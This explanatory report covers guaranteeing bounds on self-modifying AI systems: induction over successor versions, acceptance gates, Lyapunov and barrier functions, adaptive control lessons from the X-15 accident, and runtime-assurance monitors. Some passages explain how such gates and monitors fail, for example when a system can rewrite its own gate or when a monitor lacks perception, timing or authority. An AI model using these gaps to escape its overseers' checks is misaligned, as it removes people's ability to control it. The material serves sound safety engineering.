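# Guaranteeing That Self-Modifying AI Systems Stay Within Specified Bounds

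## What it means to keep a self-modifying system within bounds

A self-modifying AI system can change the parts of itself that determine what it does later. These may be the weights of a neural network (the numbers that training adjusts), program code, prompts (the written instructions a language model receives), stored memories, tools, or the rules by which the system learns. The idea dates back to at least 1950, when Alan Turing suggested that programmers build something like a child's mind and then educate it. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would start an "intelligence explosion". Language-model agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools and code now exist, so whether engineers can guarantee that such a system stays within the limits they set has become a practical question.

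A test or proof covers only the version of the program that was examined. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, points out that a safety proof applies only to particular source code, so each rewrite needs a new proof, though he suspects that re-proving slightly changed code is easier than starting from scratch. Whether a fixed system satisfies a safety property is therefore a separate problem from whether the property survives the system's next modification, a distinction Gumbau Mezquita (2026) also makes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*.

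*LTL Model Checking of Self Modifying Code* (Touili and Ye, 2019) gives a small example in machine code. The program's listing contains an instruction that pushes a value onto the stack. Another instruction overwrites one byte of memory, which turns the push into a jump that leads to a call that copies a file. An analyst who reads the listing without working out what the overwrite does will wrongly conclude that the program can never reach that call.

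### States, regions and specifications

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) defines control of system A over system B as A's ability to influence B so as to achieve A's desired subset of the state space, a definition that fits this problem well. Ellen, in *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, uses the same wording for a line of research also known as Limits to Control, whose proponents argue that control over fully autonomous AI cannot last forever.

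Brcic and Yampolskiy define a state as the condition of the universe. Nobody can write that down in full, so engineers choose the variables that matter. For an agent built on a language model, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses four: the model's parameters, its memory and context, its tools and skills, and the workflow that routes tasks. It treats the outside environment separately. Behaviour is what the system does from a given state when it receives inputs. The allowed region, which some authors call the goal region, is the set of states or behaviours that the designers specify as acceptable. The specification is the precise statement of that region used to check the system.

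Suppose a company has a program that pays its suppliers. The program contains a spending rule, a few lines of code that decide which invoices to pay, and may rewrite the rule whenever it finds a better one. The company requires that payments never exceed €1,000 a day. The program's state consists of the total paid so far that day and the current text of the rule, its behaviour is the stream of payments, and its specification is the daily limit.

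Staying within the limit is a stricter requirement than returning to it. Brcic and Yampolskiy use "stability" for tending to return to the desired region after a disturbance and "robustness" for remaining inside it despite disturbances. A program that pays out €1,400 on Monday and then pays out less until its average recovers may be stable, but it has broken the company's limit. Control also doesn't ensure that the limit is sensible, because the program could keep perfectly to a figure that ruins the company.

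### Four kinds of system, and where ordinary learning stops

In this report, self-modification is any change a system makes to the parts that determine its own later behaviour. Yampolskiy uses the word only for changes that improve nothing, such as a virus disguising its code, and has separate terms for improvement and for getting better at improving. The wider sense is more useful here because a change can break a limit whether or not it improves anything. A successor is the version that exists after a modification, whether the system edited itself in place or built the new version separately.

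| Kind of system | What changes | In the spending example | Does ordinary learning cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | Only the data it handles | The day's total rises; the rule stays as written | There is nothing to learn |
| System that tunes parameters | Numbers inside a fixed structure | The program adjusts the amount below which it pays at once | Yes |
| System that edits its code or prompts | The instructions themselves | The program writes a new spending rule | Only if the editing procedure and its possible results are part of the analysis |
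| System that builds a separate successor | Potentially everything | The program writes a new payment program and hands over the account | Not in general |

The formal model in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) helps clarify whether parameter tuning is self-modification. In this model, each action both affects the world and chooses the policy the agent will follow at the next step. A policy is a rule that takes the whole history so far and returns an action. Q-learning and SARSA, two standard algorithms that learn from rewards, do not modify their policy in this model. Their response to a given situation changes as they learn, but one fixed rule from histories to actions produces all the changes. An engineer can therefore analyse the learning procedure once, for every parameter value it might reach. Tuning still counts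 as self-modification in the wider sense, because testing only the current parameters would not cover later values.

The same approach works for code that rewrites itself. Touili and Ye model a program that can add and remove rules from a finite set. A fixed program can reproduce its behaviour by storing the current rules as part of its state, but the number of control points may grow exponentially with the number of rules. Thirty rules that can each be present or absent allow about a billion combinations. Morse and Kozsik (2026) note in *Tamper-Proofing with Self-Modifying Code* that, in computability theory, code that never changes can simulate code that does, although the theory leaves out timing and other features of real processors. The line between a fixed program and a self-modifying one therefore depends partly on what one calls program and what one calls data. For a guarantee, it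 matters more whether the argument covers everything the changeable part could become, which might be an interval of values for a payment threshold or almost any text for a rule that a language model writes for itself.

It also matters whether a system can change the process that judges its changes. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes updates that only carry over into later interactions from what it calls recursive development, where the system modifies the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future updates. In *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) draw a boundary there for agents that revise the software around a fixed model. A candidate may rewrite its own internal checks, but not the final assessment that scores it. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), an agent that builds another agent, instead of relying on its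 own future self, more directly faces the problem of giving the new agent the right goals.

### The induction that a lasting guarantee needs

Checking every future version one by one is impossible when nobody knows how many there will be, so a guarantee for all of them uses mathematical induction. R denotes the allowed region, and S₀ denotes the first version of the system, including its starting state.

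1. S₀ lies in R.
2. If a version S lies in R, and a permitted step or modification turns S into S′, then S′ lies in R.

Every version the system can reach by permitted changes is then in R, however long the system runs. A property that satisfies the second condition is an invariant, meaning that once it is true, it stays true. The condition covers the system's everyday actions as well as its rewrites, and the spending program is an example of why it must.

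Suppose the program's first rule is "pay an invoice only if the amount plus today's total is at most €1,000", and let R be the set of states in which today's total is at most €1,000. The program starts the day at zero, inside R. By the afternoon it has spent €900, and it adopts a new rule, "pay any invoice under €300 on receipt". Changing the rule leaves the total at €900, so the program is still inside R and passes a check made at that moment. Then an invoice for €250 arrives and the program pays it. The total is now €1,150, so the limit on the total, though a good specification, was not an invariant on its own.

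The fix is to restrict R to states in which today's total is at most €1,000 *and* the current rule never authorises a payment that would take the total past €1,000. Payments then preserve the first condition because the second holds. Rewrites preserve the second condition provided that the acceptance gate, the procedure that decides whether to adopt a proposed change, rejects every rule that violates it. The gate would have rejected the €300 rule before any invoice arrived. Chen and colleagues reach a similar requirement from the practical side. They want a safety check when an agent's stored state changes and another when the agent reuses that state, because a harmless note in memory can later become an instruction.

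The argument so far has assumed that the gate does not change. If the program may rewrite the gate too, R needs another clause about what future gates will accept. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues generally that constraints verified for one evaluator may fail after that evaluator is revised, and calls for evaluating both the transition and the successors that the revised mechanism produces. Alternatively, the designers can put the gate, or the limit, where the program cannot write to it.

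Small concessions in the second condition add up. Wei and colleagues allow each update to worsen performance on an older task by up to a fixed budget, so the bound on the total loss is the sum of all the budgets. If the company let every rewrite raise the daily limit by €5, a hundred rewrites could take it to €1,500 without violating the per-step rule.

Passing a test at each step is an even weaker condition, since passing a handful of test cases does not guarantee membership in R. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) reports an experiment with a gate that replayed past cases before letting an agent keep a new behavioural rule. Each validation round inspected at most two protected cases, and performance declined as the agent accumulated rules that had each passed validation. This result does not count against the induction, because its second condition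 never held.

### How strong the guarantee is

A guarantee consists of a claim about a system's behaviour, the assumptions behind that claim, and the confidence with which it holds. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which proposes AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, distinguishes formal proofs from upper bounds on the probability of violating a safety specification, and ranks both above assurance based on testing alone.

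A proof guarantees its conclusion only if its assumptions hold. For the spending program, a proof might show that no rule the gate accepts can break the limit, assuming that the ledger records every payment, no other program draws on the same account, and the computer executes the gate as written. If any of these assumptions is false, the company could overspend even though the proof is valid.

A probabilistic guarantee states the chance of failure, and for a self-modifying system it must also state the time span covered. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing a rule that breaks the limit, the chance of at least one such rule over a thousand rewrites is about 63 per cent. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) therefore requires that the false acceptance rates of the gate that approves rewrites add up to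 a finite total over an unlimited run, while the gate still lets useful changes through.

Support from tests alone is weaker, and easy to overrate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, from which one may conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles in the same conditions. But a vehicle that failed once per million miles on average would still have about a 37 per cent chance of completing a million miles without a failure. The inference also no longer holds if conditions change, for instance if other drivers become more aggressive around such vehicles. If the vehicle rewrites its own driving software, the test results apply to an earlier version and not to the one now on the road.

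Some researchers would still settle for evidence from experience. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Steunebrink (2017) discussed a draft principle, close to the second condition of the induction, under which an AI that modifies algorithms, including its own, must retain "verifiable safety of the full new system". He called this approach wrong and unsafe, and proposed that modifications be small, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible, with no proofs about them in advance. His scheme can discard a change that turns out badly, but it offers no assurance about the system's behavior before the problem is discovered.

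### Structure, outputs and effects

Bounds also differ in what they restrict. The company could require that the spending rule have at most fifty lines and never alter the ledger. These requirements limit the rule's internal structure, and reading its text is often enough to check them. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (2025) uses a similar device in proofs about code that may modify anything during execution, including itself. A "frame condition" states which parts of the machine's state may differ afterwards. Structural bounds are comparatively easy to check because, as Gumbau Mezquita notes, an algorithm can decide whether a program's description has at most a hundred states, whereas no general algorithm can decide what programs do. But a short rule can overspend as easily as a long one.

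The €1,000 limit is a bound on outputs. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a real counterpart, a research agent that edits its own software while a kernel outside its reach enforces a spending cap. Once the cost of a run has reached the limit, the kernel ends the run at the agent's next model call. Read literally, this rule lets the call that crosses the limit finish, so the actual bound is the limit plus the price of one call. On that reading, the mechanism does not meet a specification that spending must never exceed the limit.

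Effects in the world are harder to bound. The spending program could send out no more than €1,000 a day and still bankrupt the company by ordering goods on credit. To rule that out, the specification has to cover debts and deliveries, and whoever checks it needs a model of how orders turn into obligations. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* likewise distinguishes specifications over inputs and outputs from specifications over inputs and outcomes, and holds that the latter need a world model. *Limits to Control* sets a much broader requirement, defining AI safety as environmental conditions that stay within the range humans need to survive. Inspecting a program's text or its messages could not by itself establish that conditions will stay within that range.

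Undoing a modification also may not undo its effects. Restoring the old spending rule does not bring back the money already spent. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) warns that a rollback in robotics restores only the computational state, and that testing a candidate change is itself risky, so limits on trials must be in place before anyone decides whether to admit the change. Brcic and Yampolskiy call an outcome catastrophic if it rules out any return to the desired region. If a single payment could have that result, the bound has to take effect before the payment leaves the account.

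## The comparison with engineering: invariant regions and adaptive control

Engineers keep machines within limits without knowing in detail what the machines will meet. An aircraft designer cannot predict each gust, but can choose the tail, the control surfaces and the rule that moves them so that the aircraft stays close to its course in any gust up to a certain strength. In mathematical terms, the machine follows an equation

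x(t+1) = f(x(t), w(t)),

where x(t) is its state at step t and w(t) is a disturbance such as wind. The designer has no say over w but chooses f, the structure of the machine. A good choice keeps x in the allowed region for every w in the assumed range.

Some machines also adjust their own settings while they run, which engineers call adaptive control. If θ stands for the adjustable settings, there are two equations:

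x(t+1) = f(x(t), θ(t), w(t))

θ(t+1) = g(θ(t), x(t))

The same equations describe a self-modifying AI system if θ can also stand for weights, prompts or code. Engineers have decades of experience with adaptive machines, including one fatal accident, and can show mathematically when such a machine stays in its region. How much of this applies to AI depends on assumptions that an aircraft often meets but an AI system may not.

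### Invariant sets, Lyapunov functions and barrier functions

A set of states R is invariant if f(x, w) lies in R for every x in R and every disturbance w in the assumed range. This is the second condition of the induction in the previous section, applied to the motion of a machine. Since R usually contains infinitely many states, engineers can't check them one at a time, so they look for a function they can use to prove that the condition holds for all of them.

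A Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, gives each state a number that works like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl with friction. For a machine without disturbances whose resting state is 0, the function V must satisfy

V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other x, and V(f(x)) < V(x) for every x other than 0.

Because V never rises, a state that starts in the set where V(x) ≤ c stays there, so every such set is invariant. If f and V are also continuous and V(x) grows without limit as x moves away from 0, the state tends towards 0.

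A barrier function h is zero or positive inside the allowed region and negative outside it. For every x in the region and every disturbance in the assumed range, it must satisfy

h(f(x, w)) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x), with γ greater than 0 and at most 1.

The value of h can fall by at most the fraction γ in one step, so it never becomes negative and the state never leaves the invariant region. The state doesn't have to settle anywhere.

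The two functions match the earlier distinction between returning to a region and remaining in it. A machine can have a Lyapunov function and still swing outside the allowed region on its way back to rest. In *A Hybrid Approach Combining Control Theory and AI for Engineering Self-Adaptive Systems*, Diniz Caldas, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020) accordingly measure overshoot separately from stability. Their prototype, a network of sensors that monitors patients' vital signs, kept overshoot below 3 per cent in tests, whereas a barrier function would limit overshoot for every disturbance in the assumed range.

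### A controller that may retune itself

The smallest useful example has one variable x, the deviation from a target, and a controller that applies a correction u:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t), with u(t) = −k·x(t).

Let a = 1.2, so that an uncorrected deviation grows by 20 per cent each step. Let b = 1, so that the correction takes full effect. Let the disturbance w stay between −0.1 and 0.1. The gain k sets how strongly the controller reacts. The allowed region is |x| ≤ 1.

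Substituting the second equation into the first gives x(t+1) = (a − b·k)·x(t) + w(t). From inside the region, the largest possible deviation at the next step is |a − b·k| + 0.1. The region is therefore invariant exactly when |a − b·k| ≤ 0.9, which for these numbers means k lies between 0.3 and 2.1. The function h(x) = 1 − |x| is a barrier function for every gain in that range, with γ = 0.1.

The argument does not require k to stay the same. A self-tuning controller may change its gain at every step, by any rule or at random, and x will stay in the region as long as k stays between 0.3 and 2.1. An engineer can guarantee the limit without examining the tuning rule. This is the most attractive feature of the engineering approach for bounding a learning system, because learning rules are often much harder to analyse than the interval in which they operate.

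The guarantee for this interval depends on the model being accurate, however. Suppose b is really 0.5, perhaps because a valve is partly blocked. The gain k = 0.4 is on the permitted list, but now a − b·k = 1.2 − 0.2 = 1. From x = 1, a disturbance of 0.1 takes x to 1.1, and if the disturbance persists, x grows by another 0.1 at every step. The original calculation was correct, but the guarantee fails because it assumed a different value of b.

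An engineer who knows only that b lies between 0.5 and 1 can still choose a safe gain, since any value from 0.6 to 2.1 works for every such b. With a wider range, there may be no safe choice. If b may be anywhere from 0.4 to 3, then at x = 1 a correction below 0.75 is too weak for the smallest b, and one above 0.7 overshoots the far side of the region for the largest. No first action is safe for every possible b, so no method of learning b during operation can guarantee that the system stays within the limit from that starting point. Adaptive control is most useful when engineers know little about the machine, which is also when it is hardest to guarantee safety while the controller is learning.

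### Safe versions in an unsafe order

With one variable, a gain that is safe at one step is safe at every step. With two variables this can fail. Let the state be a pair (p, q), and let a system have two versions, each given by a matrix:

A₁ = [[0, 2], [0, 0]], which turns (p, q) into (2q, 0)

A₂ = [[0, 0], [2, 0]], which turns (p, q) into (0, 2p)

Left alone, either version brings any starting state to (0, 0) within two steps. A tester who ran each version separately would find both of them stable. Each also has its own Lyapunov function, V₁ = p² + 5q² for the first and V₂ = 5p² + q² for the second. If the system alternates between them, starting at (1, 0), the state grows fourfold every two steps:

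| Step | Version applied | State afterwards | V₁ | V₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | (1, 0) | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | Second | (0, 2) | 20 | 4 |
| 2 | First | (4, 0) | 16 | 80 |
| 3 | Second | (0, 8) | 320 | 64 |
| 4 | First | (16, 0) | 256 | 1,280 |

Each version lowers its own function whenever it runs. The second lowers V₂ from 5 to 4 and later from 80 to 64, and the first lowers V₁ from 20 to 16. But each version also raises the other's function by more than that other version lowers it, so after ten steps the state is 1,024 times its original size.

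A common Lyapunov function, a single V that falls at every step under every permitted version, rules this out regardless of when the system switches. The two matrices above have no such function, because V would have to keep falling along a sequence of states that grows without bound. If both 2s were 0.5 instead, V = p² + q² would fall under either version, however often the system alternated between them.

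The acceptance gate of a self-modifying system must therefore test every version against the same V, or the same region, that it used for the previous ones, because checking each version's stability separately is not enough. As a result, the gate will reject some versions that would have been harmless if the system had kept them. For example, a gate that used V₁ throughout would accept the first matrix and reject the second, although the second is just as stable on its own.

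Another remedy is to slow down the changes. Each of the two versions reaches (0, 0) in two steps, so requiring the system to keep any new version for at least two steps would also prevent the growth. This rule doesn't need a common function, but it does need a reliable estimate of how long the previous version's effects take to die away. That may be a fraction of a second for a motor, but much longer than the interval between updates for an AI system that leaves notes in its memory or contracts with suppliers.

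### The X-15 and its self-adjusting gain

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, carried Honeywell's MH-96, an adaptive flight control system designed to cope with an extreme range of conditions. In thin air at high altitude, the control surfaces have almost no effect and need a high gain, but the same gain would make the aircraft shake at lower altitudes.

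The MH-96 found the right gain by experiment rather than by measuring the air. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it raised the gain until the control loop began to oscillate "at the verge of instability", then adjusted the gain to hold the oscillation below a preset size. The designers did not need to know the aircraft's aerodynamics accurately. When engineers varied those aerodynamics in a simulator, the system let a pilot fly versions that would have been uncontrollable without it. During re-entry, it also damped the aircraft's swings earlier than the fixed-gain systems on the other two X-15s did.

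The same report describes how the method could fail. The MH-96 could command movements faster than the hydraulic actuators' limit of about 26 degrees per second. On two flights, large, slow signals saturated the electronics and masked the faster oscillation that the gain changer monitored. Because the gain changer detected no oscillation, it raised the gain past the point of instability instead of lowering it. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so when pitch control used up all their available movement, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

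Major Michael Adams died on 15 November 1967 when the X-15-3 broke up on its 65th flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the sequence in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, the motor of a wing-tip experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams lost reliable control and instruments, the aircraft drifted off its heading, and at 10:34:01 he reported a spin. By 10:34:30 the aircraft had come out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later its adaptive control system, the MH-96, went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. The aircraft began to break up at 10:34:54.

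The sources agree that the adaptive controller contributed, but differ on its place in the chain of causes. NASA's 1971 account emphasizes that saturation in one axis removed damping and control in the other, so the motions after the spin continued until they exceeded the aircraft's structural limits. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillations of the control surfaces produced the destructive loads, but they name the electrical disturbance as the event that triggered the accident. They also judge that ground control could probably have saved the aircraft by aborting the mission, and that Adams would probably have prevented the oscillations by disengaging the MH-96 when he switched to manual control. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, likewise point to electrical, control and instrument failures combined with the design of the cockpit interface. Adaptation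 alone therefore did not destroy the X-15-3, but after a successful spin recovery, the controller made it impossible for the pilot to recover from the dive that followed.

It is less clear whether a better adaptive controller would have saved the aircraft. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the flight with a reconstruction of the MH-96 and then with a modern controller they could prove stable under stated assumptions. They modelled the electrical fault as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one of the combined pitch and roll surfaces. The old controller failed and the new one completed the manoeuvre. They concluded that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with modern controllers.

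That conclusion goes further than the simulation supports. The 80 per cent loss was an assumption, and some reported events, such as the excessive wing-rocking and the recovery from the spin, did not occur in the simulation. The simulation is useful evidence that the modern controller can cope with one plausible fault. A later version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), presents the analysis more cautiously, as showing how the controller and the aircraft "might have led to" the crash.

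*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. That is a good record, though few crewed vehicles have carried such systems.

### Drifting gains and their remedies

After the accident, control theorists put more effort into adaptive controllers that they could prove stable. Around 1980 they succeeded for several designs, provided the plant (the system being controlled) had the form assumed in the proof. In a 1985 paper on the robustness of adaptive control algorithms, Rohrs and colleagues showed how much stability depended on that condition. They took a plant that the designer believes to be simple and added a fast component that the designer has left out.

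In engineers' notation, where s stands for the rate of change, the assumed plant is 2/(s + 1). The true plant multiplies this by 229/(s² + 30s + 229). The extra factor has little effect on slow signals, so a designer could reasonably ignore it. Corrective feedback of any strength is stable with the assumed plant, but with the true plant, a feedback gain above about 17 makes the loop oscillate with growing amplitude.

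The adaptive rule in such a controller keeps changing the gain as long as there is an error, meaning the actual output differs from the desired one. A persistent disturbance leaves a small error that no gain can remove, so the gain creeps upwards. In the designer's model this is harmless. In the true system, the output diverges once the gain passes 17, but everything may look normal for a long time before that, so a test that ended earlier would find nothing wrong.

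One remedy is parameter projection, which resets any setting that leaves a chosen interval to the nearest end of that interval. In the one-variable example, a controller that computed a gain of 2.4 would use 2.1. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) returned to the Rohrs counterexample and showed, by analysis and simulation, that projection keeps the whole adaptive system bounded for a certain class of neglected components. It calculates which components belong to that class and how wide the interval may be. The result therefore assumes a limit on what the model leaves out, which is a weaker assumption than that the model is complete.

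The X-15 shows why the choice of interval matters. The MH-96 had a maximum and a minimum gain, but the safe range shifted with altitude and speed. In one incident in NASA's 1971 report, the pitch gain was at its permitted maximum, far above the critical value for the conditions at the time. An interval protects a system only if every value in it is safe in every condition the system will meet, or if the interval changes with the conditions.

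Another remedy is a dead zone, where the controller stops adapting whenever the error is small enough for ordinary disturbances to explain it. In the one-variable example, the controller would ignore any difference of up to 0.1 between predicted and actual state, because w alone could account for it. This stops the slow creep as long as the disturbances stay below 0.1, but it also prevents some useful learning. If b is really 0.5 and the controller assumes 1, then without disturbances any correction of 0.2 or less produces an error inside the dead zone, and the controller keeps using the wrong value.

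NASA later combined adaptation with a conventional controller for its Space Launch System rocket. In the design NASA (2015) describes, a fixed-gain controller provides the baseline control, and an adaptive part increases the response when tracking errors become excessive and reduces it when undesirable oscillations appear. In 2013, engineers tested the software on an F/A-18 jet that flew more than 100 simulated rocket trajectories. NASA deliberately kept the adaptive part simple and linked it directly to classical measures of stability, giving up some freedom of self-adjustment so that its engineers could analyse the system's behaviour.

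### How far the comparison carries to AI

Gaveau, Rockland and Mitter (1994) reject the comparison in *Autonomy and adaptiveness*, arguing that the metaphors "dynamical system" and "machine" cannot capture systems that set their own goals and choose which problems to solve. They note that ordinary feedback systems, such as those that control manufacturing, cannot modify their own rules or criteria of evaluation. This does not show that the mathematics cannot apply, because the rules and criteria can be part of θ, and the definition of an invariant set is the same whether θ contains gains or goals. But the objection does identify the practical difficulty that an equation for g, the way the system changes, may be unavailable or too complicated to use. The scalar example avoided needing one by showing that every value of θ in an interval was safe. For an AI system, that solution depends on four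 conditions that engineers can often arrange for a machine.

**Known dynamics.** Aircraft designers can measure aerodynamic coefficients in wind tunnels and in flight, and can often say how wrong their figures might be. Even so, nobody knew that the motor in the X-15's wing-tip experiment, which had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, would arc in thin air. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) observes that aviation's safety rules assume engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation, and civil aviation did not use adaptive systems in 2016. Software that adapts itself is harder to model. Diniz Caldas and colleagues note that uncertainty in such systems forces engineers to keep revising the control model, so the guarantee has to change with the model. For an AI agent that deals with people, companies and other software,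 there is usually no equation comparable to x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t), and no agreed bound on w (a later section on models of the world discusses this problem). Known dynamics are easier to obtain for narrow quantities. A program's spending from one account, for example, follows simple arithmetic, whatever wrote the program.

The MH-96 adjusted three gains, one for each axis of rotation, inside a circuit with a fixed structure. Engineers had to change that structure themselves. After they decided to remove the aircraft's lower rudder, simulator tests indicated that two of the control loops tended to destabilise the aircraft, so they took both out. A later flight trial found that one of the loops made no measurable difference. An AI system that writes new code can make comparable structural changes by itself, and it may add new variables, such as a new store of memory or access to a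 new tool. A Lyapunov function defined on the old variables does not cover the new ones. The method still works if designers restrict modifications to a class for which they have proved a common Lyapunov function, but this limits what the system can become. It also works if the bound concerns only variables that every version shares, but this leaves everything else unbounded.

A controller needs enough **actuator authority**, meaning that it can push hard enough, and soon enough, to keep the state inside the region. Suppose the correction in the one-variable example, with b = 1, can never exceed 0.2. At x = 1, the worst disturbance then takes the state to at least 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.1, whatever rule the controller uses to choose the correction. With this limit, the largest region any controller can maintain is |x| ≤ 0.5. Raising the limit to 0.3 makes it possible to maintain the original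 region, |x| ≤ 1.

Limits on actuators can also corrupt learning. When an actuator is too weak to remove an error, an adaptive controller may keep changing its settings, which cannot help. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) reports simulations in which an adaptive controller became unstable when input limits applied but the learning rule did not account for them. Dydek and colleagues describe a controller that corrects for limits on how far a control surface can move. It calculates how much of the error comes from reaching these limits and adapts only to the rest.

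For an AI system, authority means the power to stop a payment, revoke access or shut down a process before the state leaves the region. If reviewers can freeze the spending program's account only once a day, they cannot enforce an hourly limit, however well they understand the program. This is one reason to build a limit into the account itself, or to keep a simpler backup controller ready, as the next section discusses. Designers can often provide this authority over a program's access to money or machines, but they may have none over copies of the program on other people's computers.

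Wind does not change to exploit weaknesses in a control law. This matters less than it might seem for a worst-case proof, because |x| ≤ 1 is invariant under any disturbance up to 0.1, including one chosen by an opponent who knows the controller. It matters a great deal where the real system differs from the one in the proof. In the example with b = 0.5, the permitted gains ran from 0.3 to 2.1, but those from 0.3 to 0.6 were unsafe. A tuner that picked permitted gains evenly at random would choose an unsafe one about one time in six. A tuner rewarded for keeping the gain low, perhaps to reduce wear on the actuator, would settle at 0.3, where a − b·k equals 1.05 and the deviation grows by 5 per cent a step even without a disturbance.

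The tuner can break the limit without any intention to do so, because the unsafe gains score best. The MH-96 showed a mild form of the same tendency. Its performance rule drove the gain towards the edge of stability, where small errors in the model do most harm. An AI system that optimises over whole programs has far more ways to reach such an edge, and a record of safe operation with randomly varied settings is little evidence that the settings it selects will be safe. In the one-variable example, narrowing the interval to gains between 0.6 and 2.1 would exclude the unsafe gains, but only an engineer who already suspected that b might be 0.5 would know to do it.

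## Fixed limits around a component that changes

Engineers can sometimes leave a changing component unverified and instead verify a boundary around it. The boundary consists of a monitor, a simple backup controller and a rule for switching to the backup in time. This approach is called runtime assurance because the checks take place while the system runs. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s so that operators could install new control software on a running machine without trusting it.

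In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend this approach for systems that contain AI. Traditional assurance depends on a detailed understanding of how each critical component works, which they consider infeasible for most machine learning. They call proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative. But they argue that if conventionally engineered components guard the AI, engineers can make strong claims about the whole system while assuming very little about the AI.

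### How the switch works

The design has four parts:

1. An untrusted controller proposes an action. It may learn or rewrite itself, and engineers prove nothing about it.
2. A simple backup controller stands ready. Engineers verify it and work out its recoverable region, meaning the states from which the backup can keep the machine inside the allowed region under every disturbance in the assumed range.
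3. A monitor reads the current state and calculates every state to which the proposed action could lead.
4. A switching rule decides who acts. If all those states are recoverable, the machine carries out the proposal. Otherwise the backup acts.

In the one-variable machine, an uncorrected deviation x grows by 20 per cent each step, and a disturbance adds or subtracts up to 0.1. Suppose the machine is damaged if the deviation exceeds 2, so the allowed region is |x| ≤ 2, and no correction can be larger than 0.3. The backup pushes against the deviation as hard as it needs to, up to that limit. The previous section showed that a limit of 0.3 is just enough to keep the machine within |x| ≤ 1. From any larger deviation, a persistent disturbance can push the machine out of the allowed region despite the backup, so the recoverable region is only half as wide as the allowed region.

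At x = 0.8, the untrusted controller proposes a correction of −0.1. The next deviation will be at most 0.96 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.96, so the machine carries out the proposal. If the controller had proposed +0.1, the deviation could have reached 1.16, so the monitor would have rejected the proposal and let the backup apply −0.3, which would have kept the next deviation to at most 0.76.

The next state is recoverable in both cases, so the recoverable region is invariant. The proof doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller chose its proposal, so the controller may replace all its own code between steps without affecting the guarantee, as long as the other three parts stay the same. The design also avoids the problem of two stable versions becoming unstable when they alternate, because the monitor holds every command to the same region whichever version issued it.

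Switching to the backup at the edge of the allowed region would be too late. Suppose the backup takes over at x = 1.2, well below 2, where damage begins. Even if the backup applies its maximum correction, a steady disturbance of 0.1 raises the deviation to 1.24, then to about 1.29, and past 2 on the ninth step.

The spending program's backup is much easier, since it only has to refuse payment. Refusing never raises the day's total, so every state within the €1,000 limit is recoverable, and the limiter only has to step in when an invoice would break the limit. An aircraft can't simply stop, and a hospital's purchasing system can't refuse all payments for long without putting patients at risk.

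The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the machine does useful work. If the untrusted controller modifies itself for the worse, the monitor will reject more of its proposals, and eventually the simple backup controller may run the machine all the time. The machine will still be safe, but it will no longer benefit from the adaptive controller.

### Four conditions on the monitor

The guarantee holds only if the monitor sees enough, acts in time, has the authority to act, and lies beyond the reach of modification.

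The task largely determines what a monitor can detect. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a set portion of airspace. A conventional navigation system can locate the aircraft, and a conventional guidance system can override the AI if the aircraft strays, so no part of the guard relies on machine learning. A self-driving car is harder to guard. Engineers can check a planned manoeuvre against the physics of braking, but the guard must also locate pedestrians, which usually requires a learned perception system. If that system misses a pedestrian, the guard may approve a manoeuvre that causes a collision.

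A simple emergency-braking system avoids some of this dependence, but it covers few of the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. They also mention dozens of reports from San Francisco of robotaxis getting in the way of emergency responders, which no collision detector would detect. Sometimes changing the task is better. A driverless shuttle on an isolated track doesn't need sophisticated perception, and engineers can guard it by conventional means.

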